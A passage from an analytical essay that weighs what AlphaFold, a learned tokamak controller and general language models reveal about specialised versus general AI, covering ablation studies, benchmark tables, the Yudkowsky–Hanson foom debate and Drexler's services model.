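| AlphaFold 2 | Training on hidden entries | across AI, from language models |
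| AlphaFold 2 | Self-distillation | across AI, from image recognition |
| AlphaFold 2 | Recycling | across AI, with relatives in computer vision |
| AlphaFold 2 | Sequence databases, alignments and templates | proteins |
| AlphaFold 2 | Pair table with triangle updates | attention and simpler operations, rearranged to suit distances in space |
| AlphaFold 2 | Structure module and its measure of error | chains of residues in space |
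| AlphaFold 2 | Amber, which corrects improper bonds | molecules |
| TCV controller | Actor-critic learning | across AI |
| TCV controller | Plain network for the actor, network with memory for the critic | across AI |
| TCV controller | Many simulators supplying one learning program | across AI |
| TCV controller | FGE, the physics simulator | tokamaks |
| TCV controller | Models of sensors and power supplies | TCV |
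| TCV controller | Ranges for unknown plasma properties | TCV, from past shots |
| TCV controller | Reward terms and stopping rules | each experiment |
| TCV controller | Ordinary controller that forms the plasma | TCV |

In the controller, the general and special parts are easy to separate. The network that runs on the machine and the algorithm that trained it are both ordinary. The designers put their knowledge of tokamaks into the simulator, the reward and the stopping rules. For example, Degrave and colleagues used penalties and stopping rules to keep the network away from conditions where they knew the simulator, FGE, was unreliable. For the two-plasma "droplets" experiment, their methods section describes a simulated plasma with no pressure, a disabled coil and a different model of how the plasma current changes, although they write elsewhere that they simply changed the starting state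 and the reward.

AlphaFold 2 is harder to divide into general and task-specific parts because its designers built their knowledge of proteins into the network. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper for publication, explains how in his 2021 blog post *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. Many researchers, including his own group, had tried to enforce geometric rules mathematically, whereas DeepMind's triangle updates make the rules easier for the network to learn. They apply a general technique in an arrangement that only makes sense for objects in space.

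### Removing parts of AlphaFold 2

Researchers measure how much each part of a system contributes with ablations, experiments that remove a component and compare the results. Jumper and colleagues trained versions of AlphaFold 2 without various components and tested them on the 87 CASP14 domains and on 2,261 other protein chains. They found that many mechanisms contributed to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

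AlphaFold 2's sources include BFD, a custom-made database of about 2.2 billion protein sequences, and MGnify, which collects sequences from environmental samples such as soil and seawater. "Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" reports a rerun of the CASP14 proteins with fewer sequences to draw on.

| Removed from the search | Fall in average GDT |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
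| both | 6.1 |

Removing both databases lowered the average score by more than five times as much as the two separate removals combined. The databases overlap, so either can largely make up for the loss of the other. Most individual proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few changed by more than 20 points.

AlQuraishi describes a similar overlap inside the network. Invariant point attention, part of the structure module, lets the network compare the positions of residues in three-dimensional space. It was one of AlphaFold 2's most admired inventions, and AlQuraishi was shocked that removing it made almost no difference. Removing recycling, the repeated passes through the whole network, also made little difference. But accuracy fell considerably when DeepMind removed both, presumably because each can turn a rough structure into an accurate one. The single removals alone would have wrongly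 suggested that neither mattered.

Some components matter only for certain proteins. According to AlQuraishi, training the network to restore hidden entries in the alignment was critical for proteins with few known relatives. It did not help proteins with no known relatives, because their alignments have only one row.

*Match and Correct* (2026) reports a different kind of ablation, in which the researchers switched off the triangle mechanisms in the Evoformer's first layer, then in the first two, and so on. The accuracy of the final structure dropped suddenly once the switched-off layers reached around layer 30 of 48. At about the same depth, the distances represented in the network normally begin to obey the triangle rule much better. The triangle mechanisms therefore seem to do the job their designers intended.

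But a network trained with triangle updates may come to depend on them, so skipping them afterwards doesn't show whether another network could learn to do without them. Jumper and colleagues offer a limited example. AlphaFold 2 has two kinds of triangle update, one using attention and one using multiplication. Networks trained with only one kind still produced highly accurate structures, though using both was better.

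For the more recent model described in *SeedFold* (2025), the training data mattered much more than the exact form of attention. The paper reports that a form of triangle attention that needs less computation performed about as well as the standard one on most measures, but removing predicted structures from the training data caused an immediate and significant loss of accuracy on single proteins.

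### Models with fewer built-in assumptions

Ablations test small changes to an existing design. Several groups have gone further and built new models without some of AlphaFold 2's special parts.

Meta's ESMFold replaces the alignment with ESM2, a language model that Meta trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Doing this well required learning many of the patterns that an alignment would show, so ESMFold doesn't need to search for related proteins each time it predicts a structure. It still has a pair table and geometric modules, and Meta trained it partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions.

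AlphaFold 3 keeps the triangle updates and, in a reduced role, the alignment. It drops the structure module's specialised geometry, which was designed so that rotating a protein would not change its predicted shape. DeepMind instead trained the diffusion network on randomly rotated copies so that it could learn this from examples. The simplification doesn't seem to have hurt accuracy on single proteins, since AlphaFold 2 and 3 had the same median GDT in CASP16. However, the diffusion network tended to predict compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no settled shape. DeepMind corrected this by adding structures predicted by an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data.

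*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) went furthest toward a general method. Apple's model consists of standard transformer blocks, the attention-based units that also make up most language models. It has no alignment, pair table or triangle updates. Like AlphaFold 3, it learns about rotation from rotated examples.

SimpleFold uses flow matching, a method from image generation that is closely related to diffusion. Training starts with a protein's known atom positions, x, and a set of random positions, ε. It mixes them according to a number t between 0 and 1:

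x(t) = t x + (1 − t) ε

At t = 0 the atoms are in random positions, and at t = 1 they form the protein. Each atom moves in a straight line from its random position ε to its final position x, with velocity x − ε. For example, if one coordinate of an atom starts at 2 Å and ends at 10 Å, its velocity is 8, and at t = 0.25 it is at 4 Å. The network is given these intermediate positions and the protein's sequence, and is trained to predict the velocities. To fold a new protein, it starts from random positions and moves the atoms in small steps along the predicted velocities, with a little added randomness.

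Wang and colleagues compared SimpleFold with other models on 183 proteins from CAMEO, a continuing evaluation of structure prediction programs, and on 70 from CASP14. The table gives average GDT scores. These CASP14 scores are not comparable with the official ones, which are calculated separately for each domain and come from a blind test.

| Model | Source of evolutionary information | Pair table and special geometry | CAMEO | CASP14 |
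|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | alignment | yes | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| AlphaFlow, AlphaFold 2 retrained with flow matching | alignment | yes | 80.8 | 66.1 |
| ESMFold | language model | yes | 82.6 | 62.2 |
| ESMFlow, ESMFold retrained with flow matching | language model | yes | 77.4 | 53.9 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | language model | no | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| SimpleFold, smallest version | language model | no | 74.6 | 51.3 |

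SimpleFold reaches 95% of AlphaFold 2's score on CAMEO but only 82% on the harder CASP14 proteins. Most of that loss seems to come from removing the alignment. ESMFold, which has no alignment but keeps the geometric modules, scored 16 points below AlphaFold 2 on CASP14. SimpleFold, which uses the same family of language model without the geometric modules, scored slightly higher than ESMFold on CASP14 and slightly lower on CAMEO. This suggests that evolutionary information is harder to replace than the geometric modules, although the models also differ in size, training data and training method.

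Training with flow matching may also have reduced SimpleFold's accuracy. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold both became less accurate when retrained this way. Wang and colleagues think this is because the tests compare each prediction with a single correct structure, which favours models that always give one answer. A model that can generate several shapes has an advantage on flexible proteins. SimpleFold's estimates of how much each protein's shape varies had a correlation of 0.44 with simulations of moving proteins, against 0.10 for AlphaFold 2.

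SimpleFold's network is simpler than the work behind it. Every version uses an ESM2 model with 3 billion parameters, even the smallest, which adds only 100 million of its own. Chemistry software supplies a starting geometry for each amino acid. Most importantly, the largest version was trained on about 160,000 measured structures and more than 8.5 million predicted ones, so less than 2% were measurements. The predictions came from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, and the researchers used confidence scores to choose which to keep.

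AlphaFold 2 could reach high accuracy by training only on measured structures. SimpleFold also trained on predictions from specialised programs. It shows that a general network can absorb much of what those programs learned about proteins, but not that such a network could have learned as much from the measurements alone. To test that, researchers would have to train both systems only on the same measured structures.

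### From games and language to science

The best argument for the transfer claim is that researchers have repeatedly moved methods between fields with excellent results. DeepMind became famous for programs that learned to play games, then worked on proteins and plasmas with some of the same people. Demis Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Pushmeet Kohli co-wrote both the AlphaFold 2 paper and the TCV paper. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, also co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper.

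The plasma controller is clearly related to the game programs, because it learned by trial and error in a simulated world. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) is even more closely related, because it adapted AlphaZero, the company's program for chess, shogi and Go, to treat the search for faster ways of multiplying matrices as a one-player game.

AlphaFold 2 draws less on games research. It doesn't play against itself or search through possible moves, and its general parts come mainly from research on language and images. This still supports the transfer claim, perhaps more strongly, because the methods came from many laboratories. If they had all come from DeepMind's own games research, the company's skill at choosing problems would be a more plausible explanation for the system's success.

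Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* explains why general methods might keep outperforming handcrafted ones. He argues that researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computing power gets cheaper, and eventually a method that can use much more of it overtakes the handcrafted one. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, and gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

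AlphaFold 2's success in 2020 does not fit this pattern well. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which is modest by the standards of large AI projects. After reading the paper, AlQuraishi credited the result to new ideas and excellent software engineering, although he had expected to find that DeepMind had used computing power to solve problems that other groups would have to solve with ingenuity. He estimated that university groups would have needed at least five or six years to achieve the same result. DeepMind also ran the network with several random choices of input and combined the results, but this was one of its more extravagant uses of computing and added very little accuracy.

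The later models fit Sutton's account better. ESM2 learned from raw sequences much of what alignments show, and SimpleFold learned from examples what AlphaFold 2's designers had built in. Larger versions of SimpleFold were also more accurate. The largest has 30 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest, and its average score on CASP14 was 12.6 points higher. But the last near-doubling in size added less than one point, even though the largest version also had about four times as much training data. There's therefore little reason to trust an extrapolation from the overall rate, which suggests that SimpleFold would need to be roughly 50 times larger again to match AlphaFold 2.

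Sutton's argument also depends on having enough data. A chess program can produce millions of games by playing itself, but a laboratory may need months to measure one protein. Jumper and colleagues say the geometry and physics they built into AlphaFold 2 let it learn far more efficiently from the limited number of measured structures. SimpleFold gets around the shortage only because AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold can quickly produce predicted structures for it to train on. Sutton could fairly reply that he expects built-in knowledge to help in the short run. His claim is about the long run, so a few years of protein models can't refute it.

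### Marcus's hybrid reading

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the idea that neural networks alone will lead to general intelligence, regards AlphaFold as a hybrid that combines a neural network with structure and knowledge supplied by people. In his view, its success is evidence that AI needs more built-in knowledge, and doesn't show that a bigger general-purpose network would do as well.

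Much of this is right, and DeepMind agrees with some of it. Jumper and colleagues say they built physical and biological knowledge into AlphaFold's design. The sequence alignment also comes from conventional search programs, which use rules that people wrote. These programs are essential, because accuracy falls sharply when the alignment has too few sequences.

AlphaFold 2 is a hybrid in the sense that it depends on human knowledge, but it contains few explicit rules about proteins. For example, it forms hydrogen bonds correctly without a formula that rewards them. The Amber force field does contain explicit physics, but it only makes small corrections to the finished structure. Most of what the designers knew shaped how information flows through the network, and the network learned the rest in training.

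SimpleFold makes Marcus's reading harder to defend for the geometric modules, since it did about as well as ESMFold without them. Marcus could answer that SimpleFold still received the knowledge, through predicted structures instead of through its design. That is a good answer for SimpleFold as it stands, but in giving it Marcus would accept that a general network can learn such knowledge, even if it first needs a specialised model to learn from.

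### The 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, three years before AlphaFold 2, researchers argued over what a simple design implies when DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that learned without human games. The original AlphaGo had begun by learning from games between strong players, and it used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both. A search program used this network to look several moves ahead, which usually produced better moves than the network's first suggestions. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search and of the finished games, and repeated the cycle over millions of games.

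In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about "foom", in which an AI rapidly becomes far more capable than everything else in the world. Hanson had doubted foom would happen, partly because he thought an AI's basic design mattered less than the knowledge and special components that many companies would build up over time.

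Yudkowsky made three main points. First, AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human knowledge about Go and became stronger, so accumulated knowledge was not the obstacle Hanson's view implied. Second, DeepMind pulled far ahead of everyone else without buying components from a large market of suppliers. Third, Go programs went from losing to professionals to being far better than any human in about two years, with no AI improving its own design. He thought Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress looked weaker if progress could be this fast without self-improvement.

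Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He expected the objection that Go is a closed system with known rules, in which a program can create its own experience. He replied that people had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. If someone argued that facts about the real world are much harder to acquire and that an AI couldn't absorb them quickly, he wanted that assumption written down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

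Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Sorting algorithms sort lists faster than any person, and linear regression often predicts better than people do. These tools are useful in many fields, but no collection of them had come close to general intelligence. He considered AlphaGo Zero another good tool and saw no reason to think it was the last one needed.

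He agreed that architecture matters a great deal in a simple tool. But most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. A broad AI would probably be the same, so he wanted evidence about the complexity of broad systems, such as the human brain and the most broadly capable software. He admitted that enough simple tools might one day make the complexity unnecessary, and that neither view was easy to disprove.

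One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero should still count as weak evidence for Yudkowsky, because removing complicated parts had improved the program. Hanson replied that a large terrorist attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every quiet day is evidence that they aren't, and the whole record may show no change. Likewise, a powerful new tool has to be weighed against all the time in which nobody found one. This is a fair statistical point about how often large improvements happen, but it doesn't fully answer the reader, who was interested in how the program had improved.

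In a 2018 paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus also argued that DeepMind overstated its case when it described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. The program learned without human games, but it still relied on human decisions about how to learn Go. For example, programmers supplied its search method, which it did not learn from data.

### The dispute in light of the protein models

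AlphaFold 2 strongly supports Yudkowsky's claim that architecture matters. Every group in CASP14 could use the archive of measured structures, yet DeepMind's program was far more accurate than the rest. But its architecture was complex, and AlQuraishi thought it contained enough new ideas for six or seven good machine-learning papers. DeepMind made its greatest advance on proteins by adding specialized parts, although it had made AlphaGo stronger by removing them.

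The protein models also help test the assumption that Yudkowsky wanted people to write down. AlphaFold 2 took less than two weeks to learn from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so an AI can absorb a large body of facts about the real world quickly once people have collected it. The poor results on RNA suggest that AI is still limited where people haven't collected enough data. AlphaGo Zero could generate all the data it needed from the rules of Go, and the TCV controller could practice in a physics simulator. AlphaFold 2 had neither such rules nor an adequate simulator, so its designers needed measurements.

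DeepMind's lead in protein structure prediction fits parts of both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. DeepMind pulled far ahead, as Yudkowsky would expect. But it published its method, and within two years most of the best groups in CASP were using it. When DeepMind later withheld AlphaFold 3's weights, other groups built their own versions. That looks more like Hanson's view that sharing and imitation keep any one team from staying far ahead, although the outcome might have been different if DeepMind had also kept its methods secret.

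Another reader of the exchange suggested that it would favour Yudkowsky if AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex. The protein models give a mixed result on this test. AlphaFold 3 is the best example in his favour, because it handles more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2 and its designers simplified some of the specialised parts. SimpleFold is much simpler still, but it is less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on single proteins.

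The result also depends on whether training data count toward a system's complexity. SimpleFold's network is simple to describe, but its training data contain millions of predictions from more complicated programs. Someone in the 2017 discussion pointed out that if training data didn't count, one could call any program simple by treating most of its instructions as data. AlphaGo Zero is simpler by this standard because it produced its own training games from a short set of rules.

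These protein models can't settle the original dispute, because Hanson wanted to know how complex a system must be to handle a wide range of tasks, and they predict only molecular structures. His expectation resembles a later proposal by Eric Drexler, who studies the future of technology, that general capability could come from many specialised AI services working together. Large language models are a much better test, because they handle a wide range of tasks with a fairly simple, repetitive architecture. This favours Yudkowsky's view, but the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which Hanson could reasonably count as accumulated knowledge.

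## How general-purpose models do on the same problems

The continuum claim holds that narrow and general ability lie on one scale. If so, either large language models should be getting good at predicting protein structures and controlling plasmas as they improve at other tasks, or specialized systems should be becoming general. AlphaFold 3 is broader than AlphaFold 2 but still works only on molecules, so the claim depends mainly on how well the general models do.

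### Folding proteins without tools

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, gave four leading chat models the sequences of 180 proteins and asked for the position of each residue's central carbon atom. None of the proteins had more than 300 residues, and the models could not use tools. The researchers marked the answers with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1:

TM = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²), where d₀ = 1.24 ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

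Here L is the number of residues and dᵢ is the distance in ångströms between residue i and its true position. The distance d₀ grows with the size of the protein, so that scores for short and long proteins are comparable. For a protein of 150 residues, d₀ is about 4.6 Å, so a residue 4.6 Å out scores half a point and one 10 Å out scores about a sixth. Two structures that score above 0.5 usually have the same overall fold.

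| System | FoldBench | CASP16 domains | PDB structures from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Chain with random turns | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The chat models did only slightly better than a chain that turns at random. Of their 720 answers, 707 were readable as structures, so the format was not the obstacle. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt, and a better one might have raised the scores, but the gap to ESMFold is very large. A single scale of ability would have ranked the chat models above ESMFold, because they can do many things it can't.

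### Smaller questions about a protein

*General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) tests what models can infer from a protein's sequence with a less demanding task than listing several hundred coordinates. For each protein, the models had to identify which stretches form helices or strands, which distant residues touch, and what the protein does. The test used structures released from August 2026 onward, and 12 of the proteins had no close relative in the PDB before June.

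| Model | Residues with the right local shape | Predicted long-range contacts that were right | Function named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 37% | 5 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 19% | 4 of 12 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 69% | 28% | 2 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model | 54% | 8% | not graded |
| Simple guessing | 57% | 2% | – |

Twelve proteins are too few to rank the top three models, and copies of a Claude model graded the last column. Still, the newer models clearly extract some structural information from a sequence, even though chat models can't turn it into usable coordinates. Fable 5.2's 37% falls between the CASP results of specialist programs in 2012 and 2016. The comparison is rough because the proteins were different, but the specialist programs had alignments of related sequences and Fable 5.2 did not.

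In another test, the researchers changed a single residue that an enzyme needs for its chemical reaction. Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of 58 such mutants as active. When the researchers made the same type of change at an unimportant position, it classified all 58 as active. The model can't have looked up these answers, because the altered sequences were new, but it may have recalled which residues the original enzymes need. Nobody measured whether the mutants were inactive.

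For one bacterial enzyme, YrfG, three of the models gave a different answer from the reference database about which residue takes part in the reaction. Mungall and Joachimiak then compared seven related enzymes that have experimental evidence, and the evidence for all seven supported the models' answer. However, the models' wrong answers came with the same confidence as their correct ones.

Mungall and Joachimiak did not run any specialist programs on their proteins, but they cite a benchmark called PG-LLM that compared general models with specialist programs on 276 tasks of ranking variants of a protein. The best general model beat most of the specialist programs that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialist. The preprint *General-Purpose Large Language Models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, Have Evolved Protein Design* argues that a general model can do practical protein engineering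 without special training in biology. Claims about design are harder to evaluate than predictions, because a newly designed protein has no measured structure or function until a laboratory makes it.

The newer models' improvement over Opus 4.6 on proteins may come from greater general ability or from deliberate training in biology. The companies don't publish their training data, so it is hard to tell which. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) mentions that the company's new biology group also works on training Claude in biology.

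### Whether learning to fold helps with anything else

The continuum claim is true only if skill with proteins leads toward general ability, which doesn't follow even if general ability brings some skill with proteins. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), much the same team that built Calpha, tested this directly in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model with 9 billion adjustable numbers, on 1,000 proteins. The model had to answer 12 questions about each protein, such as whether residues 23 and 147 touch, and was also trained so that the protein's shape could be predicted from its internal states. The researchers then removed all the protein-specific parts and tested the model on ten benchmarks of spatial, graph, scientific and general reasoning.

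The model's average score rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. The researchers also trained versions of the model on altered material to test whether the proteins caused the increase.

| Training material | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Protein questions with correct answers, plus the protein's shape | +3.23 points |
| Protein questions with answers worked out from a random set of points | +0.92 |
| Copying answers that the prompt already contained | −0.09 |
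| Protein questions with answers belonging to other proteins | −0.27 |

The correct answers evidently mattered, so this is the best experimental support for a link from folding to general ability, but the link is weak. The largest gain was on hard questions about graphs (networks of points and connections), which are much like tables of residue contacts. Similar training did not improve another company's model, Gemma 4. In a separate series using 50 to 4,000 proteins, the gain peaked at 3.7 points with 2,000. If folding were a step toward general intelligence, training on more proteins should have kept helping.

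Heavier training on proteins had the opposite effect. For Calpha, the team retrained all of Qwen3.5-9B on 2 billion tokens (units of text or sequence), with protein tasks making up three quarters of the language material. The model's score on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. The two projects used different benchmarks, so their results don't contradict each other. A language model may benefit from a small number of spatial puzzles but lose other abilities when trained heavily on proteins. Such a loss would fit Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that tasks sharing a network interfere with each other.

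### Language models with folding programs

A general-purpose model can call a program that predicts protein structures instead of predicting them itself. In *The virtual lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Kyle Swanson and colleagues had a group of language-model agents design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. With occasional guidance from a person, the agents chose to combine a protein language model, a version of AlphaFold for complexes and the physics program Rosetta, and wrote code to connect them. People then made 92 of the designs in a laboratory. Two bound better to a recent variant while still binding to the original virus.

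Calpha connects the chat model Qwen more closely to the structure predictor SimpleFold. Qwen reads a protein's sequence together with information from ESM2, the protein language model behind ESMFold. If the user asks for a structure, Qwen produces a special token that activates SimpleFold, which predicts the structure from Qwen's internal states. The combined system scored 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900 on the full versions of the three test sets, so a chat model can output good structures if it is combined with specialized protein models.

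Most of the accuracy came from ESM2 and SimpleFold. When Liu and colleagues connected the two directly, without Qwen, the scores were slightly higher, at 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917. In an earlier experiment with a small version of SimpleFold, Qwen scored 0.712 after protein training and with ESM2's information, while an ordinary Qwen given only the letters of the sequence scored 0.347.

Qwen did control when the folding program ran. It switched the program on every time for four kinds of request, in at least 95% of cases for a fifth, and almost never for questions that needed an answer in words. The project's larger aim is for reasoning in language to improve the structure, so that a scientist could, for example, describe what a protein is bound to and get the matching shape. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested this. When an agent calls a separate program such as AlphaFold, the agent's reasoning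 can affect the prediction only through the inputs the program accepts.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

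One of the genes makes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified this enzyme, so only the repeats and a second protein of unknown function are new. Anthropic doesn't know what the system does. People did all the laboratory work, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when the company announced them.

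A biologist at the University of Copenhagen soon disputed how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his statement that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, a Turkish summary of the same interview, names him as Mestre and adds that his team had studied the system for four years without publishing. He asked whether Claude had reached the result through its own reasoning or had drawn partly on his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to such conversations.

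If Anthropic is right, general-purpose agents took less than a day to find something that experts had thought worth years of study. But if the Copenhagen findings were in the model's training data, the agents may only have recognised a description from it. Outsiders can't tell which, because only Anthropic can inspect that data. Even if Anthropic is right, the result doesn't show a general model catching up with AlphaFold, because the agents were looking for unusual patterns in a database, not predicting a structure.

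### Large models and control loops

The learned controllers that ran on TCV and DIII-D were all networks trained for their machine and task. No one appears to have published an experiment with a general-purpose language model directly controlling a plasma, and a rough calculation shows why this would be difficult.

A language model normally has to read all its parameters from memory to produce each token. Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion parameters, which take up 18 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H200, the chip on which Liu and colleagues trained part of Calpha, reads about 4.8 terabytes a second, so each token takes at least 3.75 milliseconds. DeepMind's controller on TCV had 0.05 milliseconds for each command. In 3.75 milliseconds, an uncorrected vertical drift in the tallest plasma it controlled would have grown about 200-fold. Splitting the language model across several chips would help,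 but it would have to run 75 times faster to produce even one token in 0.05 milliseconds.

A language model would have more time to respond in a slower control loop. PACMAN, the system at DIII-D, typically completes a cycle in 20 milliseconds, which is long enough for a model to generate about five tokens. The model could choose between a few commands in that time, but it could not reason at length first. Fable 5.2 typically used about 2,500 tokens of reasoning on each of Mungall and Joachimiak's enzyme questions. Generating that many tokens would take more than nine seconds even at Qwen's theoretical speed, and a shot on TCV lasts one or two seconds.

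Language models are better suited to the work between shots. In 2023, Viraj Mehta and colleagues described an assistant that answers operators' questions by searching the written logs of two American tokamaks, DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod. A language model could also help build a small, fast specialist controller, instead of replacing it, by proposing targets or writing the rewards used to train it.

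*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses fission reactor control as a case study. Developers train a foundation model on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. This one would be broad only within the energy industry, so it is an example of widening the range of a specialized model. Speed is less of a problem in a fission reactor, but the regulatory obstacle remains. The fusion equivalent would be a model trained on records from many tokamaks, and the real test would be to run it on a tokamak whose records were not in its training data.

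### Competition mathematics

In mathematics, general models did overtake the specialists. In July 2024, DeepMind tried two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People translated the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a solution. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days.

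A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental model from OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both were language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Competition problems have since become too easy to distinguish the best general models, and developers now test them on research mathematics.

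The change was less abrupt than it looks, because AlphaProof already contained a language model and Google gave Gemini extra training on mathematical proofs before the 2025 contest. Even so, a system that could also write essays and computer programs did better than one built only to prove theorems, as one would expect if the continuum claim is true.

Mathematics suits language models better than proteins and plasmas do. People write mathematics down, so a model's training text includes millions of worked examples. A mathematical problem also contains, at least in principle, everything needed to solve it, whereas a protein's shape depends on physical facts that aren't in its sequence. AlphaFold learned the relevant patterns from an archive of measurements, stored as lists of coordinates that ordinary writing seldom discusses.

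How easily answers can be checked also matters. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, and many mathematical problems have a single answer that is easy to mark, so developers can let a model practise on new problems almost without limit. Checking a new protein structure takes laboratory work, and the simulator's accuracy limits what a plasma controller can learn from practice. The controller must also respond within a fixed time. If these differences explain the results, general models should gain most on the parts of biology that resemble reading and reasoning, such as deciding whether an enzyme has lost a critical residue, and least on producing the coordinates of a structure, which is the pattern so far.

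### Drexler's services and the general caller

Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes his alternative to a single general AI. He expected companies to build many AI services, each with a limited task, time and resources, including some that would develop new services. In his view, these services together could do whatever a general agent could, so general capability would not require one system that does everything or has long-term goals of its own.

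A chat model that calls AlphaFold looks like a small version of this. Most of the combination's breadth comes from the chat model, which can write, translate and plan without AlphaFold, though the protein structures it produces alone are close to random. The accuracy on proteins comes from AlphaFold, which is just as accurate without the chat model but needs somebody to give it a sequence and decide what to do with the result. Swanson and colleagues' experiment supports this, because the agents put together programs that nobody had designed for them. The combination can do things that neither half can do alone, such as designing a nanobody.

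A program that calls specialist models doesn't have to be general, though. PACMAN coordinates several of them with ordinary software and fixed rules for resolving conflicts. This works because engineers know in advance which models it will run and which commands might clash. When they want it to do something new, they have to add the model themselves, so the range of tasks it can do depends on them.

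Drexler was right that specialized systems would remain in use and that broader systems would use them. His account fits less well with how much a single language model now does on its own, including translation, programming and answering questions about enzymes. He could reply that a language model working on a limited request is itself a service. That is consistent with his report, but it leaves little difference between his account and the view that companies will build general AI and give it tools.

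### Whether specialists are enough

Some people conclude from AlphaFold that general AI is unnecessary. An opinion article in Diário de Notícias, a Portuguese newspaper, calls AlphaFold 2 one of the best examples of what specialised AI can do for people, and argues that companies should focus on such systems instead of racing toward AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues argue on technical grounds that an organism or program with limited resources does better by concentrating them, and that planning for every possible environment is far harder than planning for a few. For science and medicine, they recommend building the strongest possible specialised systems and having engineers combine them where necessary.

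Calpha's results support using specialized models. Putting a general model between ESM2 and SimpleFold did not improve the structures, and the general model lost some of its other abilities. No current evidence suggests that a chat model would be a sensible replacement for AlphaFold.

The best reply is that a specialist system can be built only after someone has identified the problem and gathered what is needed to solve it. AlphaFold needed decades of measured protein structures, and its successors still do poorly on RNA, for which far fewer structures have been measured. Most work consists of smaller, more varied tasks for which nobody will ever assemble an archive or build a simulator. Someone also has to decide which protein is worth studying and notice when a prediction makes no sense. Goldfeder and colleagues accept much of this, since the goal they propose in place of AGI is a system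 that can quickly learn any task that matters.

People can choose the problems and tools themselves, and with AlphaFold they mostly have. AlphaFold's success therefore doesn't show whether general AI is needed. That depends on the benefits and risks of having a machine make those choices instead.

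## How far definitions of intelligence and rules of evidence support the inference

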